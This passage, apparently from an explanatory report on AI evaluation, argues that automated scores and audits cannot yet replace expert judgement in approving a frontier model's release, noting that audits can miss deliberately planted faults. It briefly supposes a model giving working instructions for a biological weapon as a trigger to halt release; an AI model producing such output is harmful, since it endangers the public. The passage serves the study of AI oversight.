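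This permission applies only to routine replies. If a customer mentions suicide or a medical emergency, the costs in the table no longer apply, and the shop should send the conversation to a person, whatever score the chatbot's reply receives.

### Approving a frontier model's release

A developer deciding whether to release its most capable model may have scores from thousands of tests and an automated audit that found no problems. On present evidence, these cannot justify replacing expert judgement. Nobody yet knows how the model will behave in use, so there are no right answers to check the scorer against. Testing whether the scorer finds deliberately planted faults is only a partial substitute, and a single audit run can easily miss them.

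The other conditions are also hard to meet. There is no settled human baseline, and the developer usually chooses most of the tests and would profit if the model passed. A developer that lets people download the model cannot undo the release.

Scores should therefore only supplement expert judgement in approval decisions. Automated audits can also select transcripts for experts to read, but the experts should read some of the transcripts that the audit rated harmless too.

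A developer could let certain bad results stop a release automatically while still requiring people to approve it. For example, if a model gave working instructions for a biological weapon, the release would stop until experts had investigated. A mistaken stop would usually only cause a delay, so this rule needs much weaker evidence than automatic approval would.

Experts might also fail these conditions if tested, and their poor agreement about AI safety research suggests that they would on some questions. This is a good reason to distrust a confident approval from either source, but it doesn't make the score more reliable. When neither expert review nor scoring justifies a full release, the developer can start with fewer users, withhold the riskiest abilities and keep the means to withdraw the model.
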